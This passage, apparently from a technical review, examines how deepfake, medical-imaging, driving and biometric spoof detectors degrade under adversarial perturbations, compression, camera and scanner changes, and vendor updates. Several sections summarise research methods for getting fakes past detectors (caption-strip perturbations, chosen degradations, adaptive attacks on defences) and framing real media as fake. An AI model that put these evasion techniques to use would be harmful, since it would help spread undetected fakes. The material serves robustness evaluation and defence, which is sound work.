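| TIGA | Part of the generated image | 99 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 97 |

Even the lightest compression stopped nearly all SimBA attacks, and the detector caught about 98% of SimBA's fakes down to quality 30. At quality 10, however, it accepted 86% of them as real. The heavier compression is very unlikely to have restored the perturbation, so it must have damaged the evidence that the detector uses.

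Square and TIGA held up much better, since a codec's rounding preserves strong, coarse patterns. Square's patches are easy to see, while TIGA's changes look like natural features of a face, such as a slightly different hair colour or skin tone, and an invented face has no original to compare it with.

Results for video also depend on how heavily the platform compresses. Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded successfully attacked clips with H.264 in two ways, once at the default CRF 23 and once at CRF 28 after shrinking them to 360 pixels high. Against STREAM, a detector that reads the encoded file, 74% of the evasions survived the default re-encode and 45% survived the harsher one. For framing, the figures were 53% and 20%. Some of the surviving evasions were not caused by the perturbation, because the default re-encode changed the verdict on 19% of the same fakes without any perturbation.

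Perturbations prepared using several detectors and random resizing also remained effective after image processing. Mavali and colleagues imitated ordinary social-media processing by shrinking images to 75% of their size and saving them at JPEG quality 50. After this processing, the average AUC was 0.80 for images without a perturbation but below 0.1 under the strongest attack. Much heavier damage to the images weakened the attack, but the average AUC stayed below 0.5, ranging from 0.28 to about 0.44.

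An attacker can also plan for the platform's processing. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, designed perturbations to survive resizing, compression and screenshots. They confined the changes to a strip like a meme caption, covering 22% of the picture's height, and limited them to 16 brightness levels. On clean images, a CLIP-based detector had an AUC of 0.996 and passed 5.5% of the fakes as real. Under attack, its AUC fell to 0.705 and it passed 78% of the fakes. When a single pattern was reused on many images, the detector passed 34.5% of them as real.

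The detector also assigned higher confidence to its wrong answers. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.17 to 0.25. Moderators who review only clips with uncertain scores would therefore miss many of these fakes.

The size of the effect is uncertain. A second analysis of the same detector and strip gives an AUC of 0.938 under attack, with 36% of fakes passing as real. The main results also report 88.5% accuracy alongside the 78% figure, which is possible only if fewer than 15% of the images were fake, but the paper describes a balanced collection. The real photographs come from STL-10, whose images are only 96 pixels wide, so the near-perfect clean score may partly reflect blur from enlarging them.

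### Ordinary degradation as an attack

Ordinary image degradation may be enough to get a fake past a detector, without an adversarial perturbation. Mavali and colleagues blurred images, halved their size, saved them at JPEG quality 20 and added noise, which lowered the average AUC of the four detectors from 0.875 to 0.666. UnivFD lost less than 0.02, but DRCT-ConvB fell from 0.86 to 0.47. The person degrading the images needs to know only which way the detector's verdicts tend to shift.

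That direction matters because a detector still has to classify the input when the evidence is gone. If degraded inputs tend to score as "real", as crisis footage did for Skyra and BusterX++, poor quality hides fakes. Du and colleagues saw the same with their ResNet-50 detector. Under heavy grain (Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), it passed every attacked fake as real, including those from SimBA, almost none of which had passed under very light grain. Their Swin detector, which uses a different type of network, passed only 32% of the SimBA fakes under the same heavy grain.

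An attacker can also choose which degradation to apply, whereas a robustness test usually averages over many. Suppose the invented fake-video detector still catches 75% of fakes under nine common settings but only 20% under a tenth. A test that weights the ten equally gives a true-positive rate of 69.5%, but the rate is only 20% against an attacker who has found the tenth setting. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, an earlier attack, R²BA, which chooses among ordinary blur, compression, noise and lighting changes, succeeded on an average of 99.6% of fakes, using at most 1,000 queries per fake.

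Operators cannot easily screen out such files, because many genuine clips are blurred or heavily compressed too. Even added perturbations can be hard to tell from ordinary compression. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) looked for attacked images by measuring how much a smoothing filter changed a detector's score. In a test that combined two detectors, this method separated attacked images from ordinary JPEGs with an AUC of only 0.53.

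### Defences and attackers who know them

A defence can stop every attack in a test because the attacks were not designed to defeat it. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that defences not tested against strong, tailored attacks have often turned out weaker than their developers reported. An adaptive test avoids this problem by giving the attacker knowledge of the defence.

In *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*, Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that nine detectors of fake faces in video depend heavily on how strongly brightness fluctuates at different speeds. Filtering and re-encoding can change these fluctuations. They trained their own detector, SpInShield, on clips in which a second network had distorted the fluctuations. The table compares SpInShield's average AUC with that of the best rival in each test.

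| Test | SpInShield | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Clean clips | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| Four fixed distortions of the fluctuations | 0.889 | 0.676 |
| Four chains of codecs and platform processing | 0.833 to 0.899 | 0.754 to 0.831 |
| Attacker who knows the detector | 0.660 | 0.595 |

SpInShield lost little performance under the fixed distortions and led by 21 points. Its lead shrank to less than 7 points against an attacker who tailored the distortion to each video and detector. It was still the best detector tested, but a certificate based on the first three rows would have greatly overstated its protection.

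Adversarial training worked best of the defences tested here. Cakiroglu and colleagues propose Tau-Anchor, a detector that starts from a network trained to resist perturbations and then trains on attacked real and generated clips. It caught 78% of CivicBench's fakes without an attack, 67% after changes of 2 levels and 59% after changes of 4. The share of real clips it flagged in the framing test rose from 8% without an attack to 14% at 2 levels and 22% at 4. Longer and more varied attacks produced almost no further evasions at these sizes.

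Tau-Anchor protects against only a limited range of changes. On AIGVDBench, changes of 16 levels evaded it on 97% of the attacked clips. It also had to be trained on attacks in both directions. In the framing test at 4 levels, a version trained only on attacked fakes flagged 27% of real clips, while the full version flagged 21% of the same clips.

A less demanding option is to replace only the pretrained network inside a detector. Mavali and colleagues swapped UnivFD's CLIP for two adversarially trained versions. This reduced the AUC on clean images from 0.914 to 0.883 and 0.844. Under the strongest attack, it raised the AUC from almost 0 to at least 0.6, and to more than 0.7 for the more robust version. But they reused attacks from their earlier experiments instead of designing new ones against the defence. When Cakiroglu and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of a video detector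 built on the more robust version, changes of 4 levels cut the share of fakes it caught from 39% to 24% and made it label 62% of real clips as fake.

The form of the attack also matters. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) tested FORGE, an adversarially trained video detector, against an attacker who knew the detector. FORGE's F1 score was 0.50, compared with 0.25 and 0.18 for two other detectors. The attack changed numbers inside the network rather than pixels, so the scores do not show how FORGE would perform on an altered upload.

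Ensembles, which combine several detectors, help only if their members fail on different inputs. Demchenko and colleagues attacked one autoencoder at a time, and the attack still worked on detectors that combined three. When Jiang and colleagues prepared attacks without knowing the target's method or its training images, average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%, about the same as guessing. Detectors that all measure restoration error are therefore poor backups for one another. A detector that relies on different evidence might be a better backup, but the attacks in *TIGA* also worked on several designs.

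Input purification is meant to remove a perturbation before the classifier runs, for instance by compressing the image or regenerating it with a diffusion model. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression as a defence for AI agents that read web-shop pages. The agents were right on 40% of attacked pages when the attacker did not know about the compression and on 8.3% when the attacker knew. The sample was small and the task was not fake detection, but the result applies to any platform that plans to rely on its codec for protection.

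More elaborate purifiers can share a weakness. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), several purifiers stopped ordinary attacks, but an adaptive attack designed against one also worked on others. Keeping a purifier secret therefore gives limited protection if the attacker can practise on a public one.

The strength of an adaptive test depends on how much computing time the testers have. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) limited its adaptive attack to 20 steps and 240 recordings because every step required repeated runs of the purifier. On one detector, the new defence had a combined error of 14.2%, compared with 15.8% for the best simple transformation. This small advantage may not last, because an attacker targeting a single recording can work on it for far longer.

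CivicBench has a similar gap. Cakiroglu and colleagues ran an attack that makes 1,000 queries per clip through the 360-pixel conversion, but not the stronger attack that uses full knowledge of the detector. At 4 levels, the query attack made STREAM flag 38% of real clips as fake. It got none of 34 fakes past Tau-Anchor and made that detector flag no real clips beyond the 5% it flagged after the conversion alone.

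### Why a certified error rate does not predict attacks

A new phone or codec changes a detector's inputs regardless of which detector the platform uses, but attackers choose their inputs in response to the detector. If the operator certifies one version and keeps it in service, anything attackers learn about it stays useful until the operator changes it.

Even without perturbations, attackers can make the certified true-positive rate irrelevant by choosing which fakes to upload. Suppose the invented detector is certified to catch 75% of fakes, but some attackers can check its verdict privately and upload only the fakes that pass. On those uploads the true-positive rate is zero. If they account for half of all uploaded fakes and the other half resemble the test set, the overall rate is 37.5%, even though the detector hasn't changed and the original test may have been sound.

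Restricting access to scores makes this harder, but the attack on HIVE needed no queries to prepare. Updating the detector can invalidate what attackers have learned. But the old test results then apply to a version no longer in use, and perturbations made for that version may still work on the new one.

Standard collections of attacked images are useful for comparing detectors. *RAID* (2025) provides a collection designed to transfer between detectors, and found weaknesses in seven detectors. But its images do not adapt to the detector being tested, and developers can train on them. A good score shows resistance to known attacks but sets no upper limit on how well a new attack could work.

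A certifier can still report useful results by stating what the attacker knew, how large a change they could make, how many queries they had and whether the attack went through the platform's real processing. Cakiroglu and colleagues also recommend testing both evasion and framing at the threshold used in service. Test attacks can prove that the tested version has a weakness, but not that it has none.

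## Experiments with changed cameras and scanners

Hospitals, carmakers and phone owners change cameras for reasons unrelated to detectors, and the buyer may not know that a developer set a detector's threshold using images from the old camera.

### What differs between two cameras

Two cameras pointed at the same scene produce different images even before any software runs. Each lens spreads a point of light into a small blur, and the shape of that blur varies between lenses. A sensor with smaller photodiodes collects less light per pixel, so its pictures are noisier. Colour filters may also differ slightly in the mix of wavelengths they let through. At a higher resolution, the same tumour or pedestrian covers more pixels.

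The image signal processor then adds differences in noise reduction, colour, tone and sharpening. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) swapped the stages of a simulated camera and found that denoising methods leave different residues and demosaicing methods rebuild edges and textures differently. According to *Perceiving Better Moments* (2026), processing varies so much between phone makers that the industry commonly trains image-enhancement software separately for each device.

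Moving a camera changes the apparent size and shape of objects, and which ones block others from view, even if the camera itself stays the same. Field comparisons often mix the effects of position with those of the camera, because different cameras are usually mounted in different places.

### One mammography threshold on four makers' scanners

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a neural network to find breast cancer in mammograms. They set its threshold so that sensitivity equaled specificity on 3,221 cases from a Hologic scanner, then applied it unchanged to about 4,000 cases from each of three other makers' scanners. The AUC changed little on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially. They restored most of the balance by aligning the new scores with the old ones, without using any diagnoses.

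The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Scanner | Country | Index before alignment | Index after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE Healthcare | UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The old threshold failed badly on the Giotto scanner. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a Youden index of 0.295 instead of 0.651 means every score moved by about 1.45 standard deviations. Either sensitivity or specificity would then be near 99%, and the other near 30%.

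Youden's index barely changed on the other two scanners because it is a poor measure of the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Suppose both are 82%, which gives an index of 0.64. If a new scanner raises every score by 0.3 standard deviations, sensitivity rises to 89% and specificity falls to 73%, but the index only falls to 0.62. The hospital would flag 27% of cancer-free images instead of 18%, and an auditor who looked only at the AUC or Youden's index would see almost no change.

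The Giotto scanner was also the only one in Hungary, so the patients and clinics differed as well as the machine. Whatever caused the scores to shift, alignment raised the index to the level of the other scanners, so the network could still distinguish cancers from healthy tissue.

### How to align scores without diagnoses

The method applies histogram matching, an old technique for standardising the brightness of pictures, to the detector's scores:

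1. Score a reference set from the old scanner and an alignment set from the new one. For each score, work out what share of its own set lies below it.
2. Fit a curve of straight segments that links scores with equal shares. If 90% of the old scores lie below 0.6 and 90% of the new ones lie below 0.8, the curve turns 0.8 into 0.6.
3. Convert every later score from the new scanner with this curve and compare the result with the old threshold.

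The curve keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't raise an AUC that a new scanner has lowered. But it also restores the calibration of individual scores, which moving the threshold doesn't do. The network's calibration error was 0.13 on the reference scanner, 0.29 on a new one and 0.14 after alignment.

About 250 unlabelled cases (1,000 images) from the new scanner were enough for stable results. Roschewitz and colleagues note that many screening sites collect 500 cases within days. They fit a separate curve for each scanner at a site, so an update to one does not affect the curves for the others.

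They also simulated a software update by sharpening the Hologic images from a certain week onward. The balance shifted suddenly and substantially, although the patients and the hardware had not changed. Alignment, refitted each week on the previous two weeks of scans, soon restored the balance. On that schedule, the first week after an update gets no useful correction, because the curve is still fitted only to scans from before the update.

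The method makes the detector flag the same share of images as before, so it assumes that the share of patients with cancer stays roughly the same. A change in that share matters little in breast screening because most flagged images are cancer-free. With sensitivity and specificity at 82.5%, a doubling of cancers from 2% to 4% of images should raise the flagged share only from 18.8% to 20.1%. The assumption matters far more when most flagged items are real targets. If fakes rose from 10% to 20% of clips, alignment would cut the invented fake-video detector's true-positive rate from 75% to about 42%. An operator who knows the new prevalence can resample the reference set to match it, but Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear.

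Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, tested this weakness on dividing cells in breast tumour slides. They trained small networks on slides from two scanners and tested them on a third, rotating the scanners. Their own correction adds a constant to every score, chosen so that the small network agrees as closely as possible with a much larger model on unlabelled cells. With five or more images, it came within 0.005 F1 of a threshold chosen using the new scanner's labels. Holding the share of alarms fixed did almost as well while the share of dividing cells stayed near its usual level, trailing by 0.002 and 0.019 for the two network designs. When they changed the share of dividing cells to 20% or 60%, this method trailed by 0.061 to 0.083.

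Assuming that only prevalence had changed was worse still. On one scanner, 35% of the cells were dividing and a small network flagged 21%. Standard methods for estimating prevalence attributed the network's lower scores to a drop in the share of dividing cells, which they estimated at 4% to 9%. Across the three scanners, F1 was between 0.52 and 0.55 with these methods, compared with 0.725 for the same network with no correction.

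Setting a new threshold by shifting the scores raised the small network's F1 from 0.725 to 0.762, still below the large model's 0.814. F1 rose to 0.777 when Gao and colleagues also re-estimated the averages that the small network uses to normalise its internal signals. Retraining it with unlabelled images from the new scanner gave 0.788.

### Moving the cameras on a car

Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, used a driving simulator to isolate the effect of camera position. They attached two sets of six virtual cameras to the same car, one positioned as on an SUV and the other as on a subcompact. The subcompact set was 50 centimetres lower, its front and rear cameras were 90 centimetres closer together, and its left and right cameras were 20 centimetres closer together. The cameras were otherwise identical, and both sets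 recorded the same traffic simultaneously. The researchers trained six detectors on each set to locate vehicles and people in three dimensions, then tested them on both.

They report mean average precision, or mAP. For each kind of object, a tester lowers the threshold step by step, records precision and recall at each step, and averages the precision over the range of recall. The mAP is the mean of these averages. Under the rules of nuScenes, the driving benchmark they followed, a detection counts as correct only if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre, with limits from 0.5 to 4 metres. Because mAP covers all thresholds, changing the threshold can't reverse a drop in mAP.

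Switching to the other set of cameras lowered mAP by 19.6 points on average, but by only 7.2 points for the two versions of a detector called BEVFormer. The table shows mAP on the subcompact's cameras. The last column is for detectors trained on SUV images that a neural network had redrawn from the subcompact's viewpoint.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on redrawn images |
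|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

A test on one car model would mislead a carmaker choosing a detector for another. StreamPETR ranks third of the six detectors when trained on the subcompact's own images and fifth when trained on the SUV's images.

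Embacher and colleagues attribute the differences to how each detector maps flat images to positions in space. For each point on a fixed grid around the car, BEVFormer uses the known camera positions to calculate where that point appears in the images, and reads the image features there. If a carmaker lowers a camera, the calculation changes accordingly, and much of what the network has learned still applies. BEVDet works in the opposite direction, projecting image features outward onto the grid, and was more sensitive to camera changes.

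PETR and StreamPETR have no such grid. They keep a list of candidate objects and refine their positions in learned steps, which apparently become fitted to the camera positions in the training data. On the subcompact, PETR's average error in locating an object grew from 0.74 to 1.25 metres. DETR3D also calculates where its candidates should appear in each image, yet it lost 16.4 points, so explicit geometry alone does not prevent losses. The researchers did not test their explanation by changing one part of a detector at a time.

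Training on redrawn images reduced the average loss on the subcompact from 18.5 points to 7.8. It did not help BEVDet, and it requires retraining for each new camera arrangement.

Other experiments change the sensor instead of the mounting. In *RAW-Adapter* (2025), a network that labels every pixel of a street scene scored 57.55 with the phone camera it was trained for, 54.21 with the colour response of a similar iPhone, and 48.80 with that of a Samsung Galaxy S9. Object detectors in the same paper lost only a little when the camera changed. *UniISP* (2026) trained image-processing software on low-light Sony photographs and used it on Nikon ones, where an object detector scored 32.1 mAP, 2.1 points below a baseline that used the raw sensor data. The scores come from different tasks, so they don't show that position always matters more than electronics. The Samsung's colour response lowered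 the pixel-labelling network's score by 8.75 points, more than BEVFormer-S lost when the cameras moved.

### Exposure settings and event cameras

A camera's settings can matter as much as its make. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, photographed 1,000 pictures under six kinds of lighting, using automatic exposure and 27 manual combinations of sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. Twelve image classifiers averaged 90.7% accuracy on the original pictures and 34.2% on the automatically exposed photographs. The best single manual setting raised this to 58.3%, and choosing the best setting for each photograph and classifier would have raised it to 77.3%. The lighting was deliberately varied and often harsh, so accuracy should fall less in ordinary use.

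The proposed remedy is to take several photographs at different settings and keep the one on which the classifier is most confident. This gave 59.8%. The method often picked photographs that look far too dark or too bright to a person, so an engineer cannot judge by eye whether a new camera suits a detector. *POS-ISP* (2026) similarly found that object detectors generally do better on low-light images when software processes them for detection than when the camera does its own processing.

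Re-estimating a network's internal averages helped with the tumour slides but not with badly exposed photographs. On a companion set of pictures shown on a screen, Baek and colleagues found that it lowered one classifier's accuracy from 39.2% to 34.2%. Choosing better exposures instead raised accuracy to 73.8%.

Experiments with event cameras show which settings reduce the information a detector receives. Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal when its brightness changes by more than a set trigger level, and the camera records no frames. In *Sensor Generalization for Adaptive Sensing in Event-based Object Detection*, Saha, Schuster and Stricker (2026) simulated such cameras on cars and measured how precisely detectors found other vehicles. The table gives the average precision of their better detector, trained either on the default settings alone or on seven groups of settings.

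| Change to the camera | Trained on default | Trained on seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| Trigger level halved | 52.0 | 53.9 |
| Trigger level doubled | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| Pause after each signal set to 50 ms | 48.7 | 50.1 |
| View narrowed from 90° to 45° | 34.7 | 41.3 |
| View widened to 135° | 32.1 | 41.3 |
| View widened to 160° | 7.1 | 17.6 |

The detector handled the extra signals from a more sensitive camera, but its precision fell by almost half with a less sensitive one, which sends too few. Training on varied settings helped even at a 135° field of view, which was not among the seven training groups. Precision at 160° still reached only 17.6, although that setting was among them, probably because such a wide view makes vehicles small and distorted.

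### Spoof detectors on unfamiliar sensors

Systems that recognise people by fingerprint or iris need a spoof detector to reject copies, such as a latex finger or a printed eye. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reports on the latest round of a competition that has tested fingerprint spoof detectors since 2009. This round added fingerprints photographed with phones, and for the first time the organisers supplied no training data. The phone track had one entry, from the company Dermalog. The entry used one small network to check that the picture showed a fingertip and another to look for signs of forgery, and it rejected any finger that scored below 50 out of 100.

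| Phone | In training data | Real fingers rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 7 | Yes | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| iPhone X | Yes | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Samsung Galaxy S7 | Yes | 0% | 0.6% |
| Huawei P20 Pro | No | 93.5% | 0.1% |

The detector accepted only 47 of 720 photographs of real fingers from the Huawei phone. Its accuracy across all four phones was still 87.3%, because most of the test images came from the iPhones.

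Orrù and colleagues suggest calibrating such detectors for each device, but they give no AUC, so it is unclear how much a lower threshold would have helped. The detector may have rejected nearly every finger only because all the scores had dropped, as in Case A. But another of the competition's tests on the Huawei phone suggests a worse problem, because the detector rejected 95.3% of real fingers and 95.2% of fakes. At that threshold, its verdict carried no information about whether a finger was real. The phone may not be the only cause, since the Huawei photographs came from a different university than the others and the fakes were made of a partly different set of materials.

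Results are similar for contact fingerprint readers. *An Open Patch Generator based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2023) trained a detector on one reader and tested it on another, for every pairing of four readers. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 87%. One explanation, from *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2020), is that different readers give the same kind of fingerprint different textures.

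Results on "unseen" sensors need to be checked against the training data. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models*, trained iris spoof detectors on near-infrared images from several collections and tested them on one they had left out. A detector built on DINOv2, a large pretrained network, had an equal error rate of 1.8% on a collection from Warsaw, but three of the training collections included images from the same camera model. The rate was 10.7% on a collection whose cameras did not appear in the training data.

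Moving from near-infrared to visible light raised error rates much more. Nine of the ten detectors had equal error rates between 39% and 50%, where 50% is guessing. The tenth had an equal error rate of 18%, but it rejected 46% of real eyes at a threshold that let through 5% of fakes. Differences in the fakes may explain some of the increase, since the visible-light collection included eyes shown on screens and the training data did not.

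In several of the pretrained networks, the features of real and fake eyes stayed at least as far apart, relative to their spread, as on familiar images. Anand and colleagues suggest that a misplaced threshold explains part of the failure, but it can't explain all of it, because the equal error rate already allows for the best choice of threshold. More likely, the last stage of the detector was combining the features with weights that no longer suited them. Retraining only that small stage on labelled visible-light images might then recover much of the loss.

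### Which changes a new threshold can repair

The new mammography scanners mainly shifted the scores, as in Case A, so recalibration was enough. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same in cancer detection at two hospitals that stained their tissue slides differently. These changes altered sharpness, tone or colour but left the shapes in the tissue visible.

A detector that relies on more delicate evidence can also lose that evidence when the scanner changes. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) tested a classifier that predicts from a thumbnail how a laboratory preserved a tissue sample. Its AUC was 0.88 on slides from other Leica scanners and 0.72 on slides from Philips and 3DHISTECH scanners. The paper's suspected causes are differences in colour calibration, optics and the way each machine makes thumbnails.

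Lost resolution is usually harder to repair than added noise. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a lung-nodule detector found 45% of nodules in ordinary CT scans, 41% in noisier scans at a quarter of the radiation dose, and 26% in scans with slices 5 millimetres thick. The test used a single threshold, so a lower one might recover some of the missed nodules but would also raise more false alarms. Changing the threshold cannot restore the detail lost when a thick slice blends a small nodule with the tissue around it.

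Large changes in viewpoint, field of view or wavelength lowered scores that are calculated across all thresholds, so the remedy is retraining, a different detector or a different camera rather than a new threshold. The size of the loss depends on the detector, as BEVFormer's result shows.

An operator cannot tell from score alignment which kind of change has occurred. Alignment gives the new scores the same overall distribution as the old ones even if scores from the new camera no longer separate targets from harmless inputs. The share of alarms then looks normal while the detector misses targets, so the operator still needs a sentinel set.

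## Observations of detectors in use

In the years after a detector is tested, a hospital may replace its scanners, see a different mix of patients and hire staff with different habits. Field studies measure the combined effect of such changes, including those no experimenter thought to simulate. They rarely show how much each change contributed, because nobody holds the others constant. One of the best-documented cases comes from breast screening in England.

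### A mammography detector on new images

The National Health Service (NHS) screens women for breast cancer every three years, and two people read each mammogram. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether version 1.2 of Google's mammography system could replace the second reader. They began with stored images of 115,973 women from five screening services, mostly taken in 2015 and 2016. They used 39 months of follow-up to also count cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one. The system found 54.1% of all these cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both percentages look low because the count includes cancers that the screening missed. Of the cancers found at the screening itself, the system detected 91.3%. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%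 for the first reader, a difference within the five-point margin set in advance.

A large test at several sites, with a pass mark fixed beforehand, could support a product certificate. The researchers had also chosen a separate threshold for each service, using other images from that service.

From November 2023 to February 2024, the researchers ran the system at 12 sites belonging to two of the services, both in London. It scored the mammograms of 9,266 women, but its results did not affect their care. The starting threshold came from images taken in 2016. The researchers wanted the system to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did. Because they could not yet know which women had cancer, they used the recall rates to adjust the threshold after about two weeks.

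| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System, starting threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| System, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

At the starting threshold, the system flagged about 440 of 3,678 women, while the first readers flagged about 175. In live use, many of the extra cases would have gone to arbitration, where a panel settles disagreements between readers. Adjusting the threshold brought service 1 roughly to the two-point target. Service 2 still missed it by more than three points, even though the new threshold was based on images from the same winter.

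The system could still tell cancers from healthy tissue. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 on both the old images and the silent run, with cancers counted over a similar period in each. This is close to Case A, in which scores rise but stay in much the same order. The rise need not have been large. If scores follow a bell curve, adding a third of a standard deviation to each one raises the flagged share from 6.5%, the system's average on the old images, to about 12%.

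The matching AUCs are weaker evidence than they look, because only 73 of the 9,266 women had a cancer that doctors confirmed in time for the study. With so few cancers, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

### New machines or different women

Kelly and colleagues name three likely causes of the shift: newer machines, changes in how human readers work and a different mix of cases. The evidence is most direct for the newer machines. Among the old images, the system recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women examined on a Hologic Lorad Selenia, but 10.9% of the 4,692 examined on the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions. It performed about equally well on the three makers' machines overall, so a hospital could not have learned of the problem with the newer model from a certificate that listed approved makers.

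If both London services had moved entirely to the newer model by 2023, these figures would predict a recall rate of about 10.9%, slightly below the observed 11.3% and 12.3%. The comparison is not controlled, since the two models were used on different women and may have been at different sites. But Roschewitz and colleagues produced a similar jump by changing only image sharpness in their simulation.

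The known differences between the women are too small to explain the rise. Screening found cancer in about 0.8% of them, so even twice as many cancers would add less than one percentage point to the recall rate. On the old images, the system recalled 7.1% of first-time attenders and 6.5% of all women, so even a group made up entirely of first-time attenders would have a recall rate well below 11%. The median age hardly changed. The women may have differed in some way that nobody measured.

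Kelly and colleagues report that the human readers' results moved in the opposite direction. Readers became more specific between the two periods, especially at service 2, so they recalled fewer healthy women. If the women's breasts had simply come to look more suspicious, the readers should have recalled more women. This also suggests that the machines were responsible, though less firmly, because readers can change their habits and compare a mammogram with earlier ones.

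Comparing a system with human readers creates a further problem, because the readers' own decisions can change. At service 1, the gap between the system and the first reader shrank from 7.5 points to 2.0 after the adjustment, but nearly one point of that reduction came from the first readers recalling more women in the later weeks.

The newer machines probably caused most of the rise. Comparing 2023 recall rates by machine model within each service would be a good test. Kelly and colleagues expect that operators can correct moderate drift by adjusting the threshold, but that a substantial change in how machines take images may require retraining.

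### Updating the detector

A hospital can get different results from the same scanners because vendors also update the detectors. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography detector, on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. All the images came from one model of Siemens machine. Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer.

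The newer version was better on average. Its AUC for screen-detected cancers was 0.976, up from 0.949 for the older version, and it gave 93.5% of these cancers a score of 10, up from 87.1%. It also gave a 10 to slightly more examinations overall (10.7%, up from 10.1%), so a clinic that reviewed every examination scored 10 would have about 5% more to review.

Of the 200 interval cancers, which appear between screenings, the old version gave 90 a score of 10 and the new version gave 89 that score. But 23 women had moved up to a 10 and 24 had dropped below it, nearly one in eight in each direction. A certifier who compared only the totals would miss these changes.

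The test used archived images from 2009 to 2018, so it does not show what happened in any clinic that installed the update. It does isolate one cause, which the London study could not do.

### Tests on fakes from circulation

Outside researchers usually cannot run a fake-video detector silently on a platform's uploads, so they collect items that the public has already seen and questioned. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Many came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that began with journalists and fact-checkers. Others came from X, where Community Notes lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. The collection is still widely used to test detectors, although it contains nothing from the newest generators.

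Three open-source video detectors had an average AUC of 0.93 on the collections used in their original publications and 0.55 on this one. The paper's summary gives the average fall for video as 50%, a figure later papers repeat, but its table gives 41%. Both percentages understate the loss, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and the detectors had lost almost nine tenths of their advantage over it. The best commercial video detector reached 0.79.

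Unfamiliar generators were part of the cause. Two of the open-source detectors were on average 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, than on the rest. After Chandra and colleagues retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection, the difference shrank to about 5%. Retraining also raised the best detector's AUC on the remaining clips from 0.63 to 0.82, so platform compression had left a good deal of evidence in the files that the original detectors had not learned to use.

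Poor tuning also lowered the measured accuracy of open-source detectors. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) trained one of the simplest image detectors in the comparison with better settings. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 81%, just below the best commercial detector's 82%.

A successor, *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on politics. It tested academic, government and commercial detectors, along with general-purpose chatbots, on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media since 2018. These included some authentic ones that people had wrongly called fake. The table shows some of the results from September 2025. HIVE is the service that Mavali and colleagues had attacked.

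| Detector | Accuracy, images | AUC, images | Accuracy, videos | AUC, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everything fake | 86% | 0.50 | 82% | 0.50 |
| Incode | 91% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.45 |
| HIVE | 84% | 0.94 | 45% | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 85% | 0.97 | 69% | 0.85 |

Accuracy is almost useless as a measure here because most of the items are fake. Incode, which is built for identity checks and rejects pictures without a clear face, was right on 91% of the images it accepted, but its scores ranked fake images above real ones little better than chance. On videos, every commercial tool was less accurate than labelling everything fake would have been.

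HIVE ranked the videos fairly well but missed 66% of the fakes. The published rates imply that it classified 93 of 141 fakes as real and flagged 3 of 32 real videos as fake, although the paper's text describes the opposite tendency. The sample of 32 real videos is too small to show how many false alarms a lower threshold would add, since 3 out of 32 is compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from 2% to 25%.

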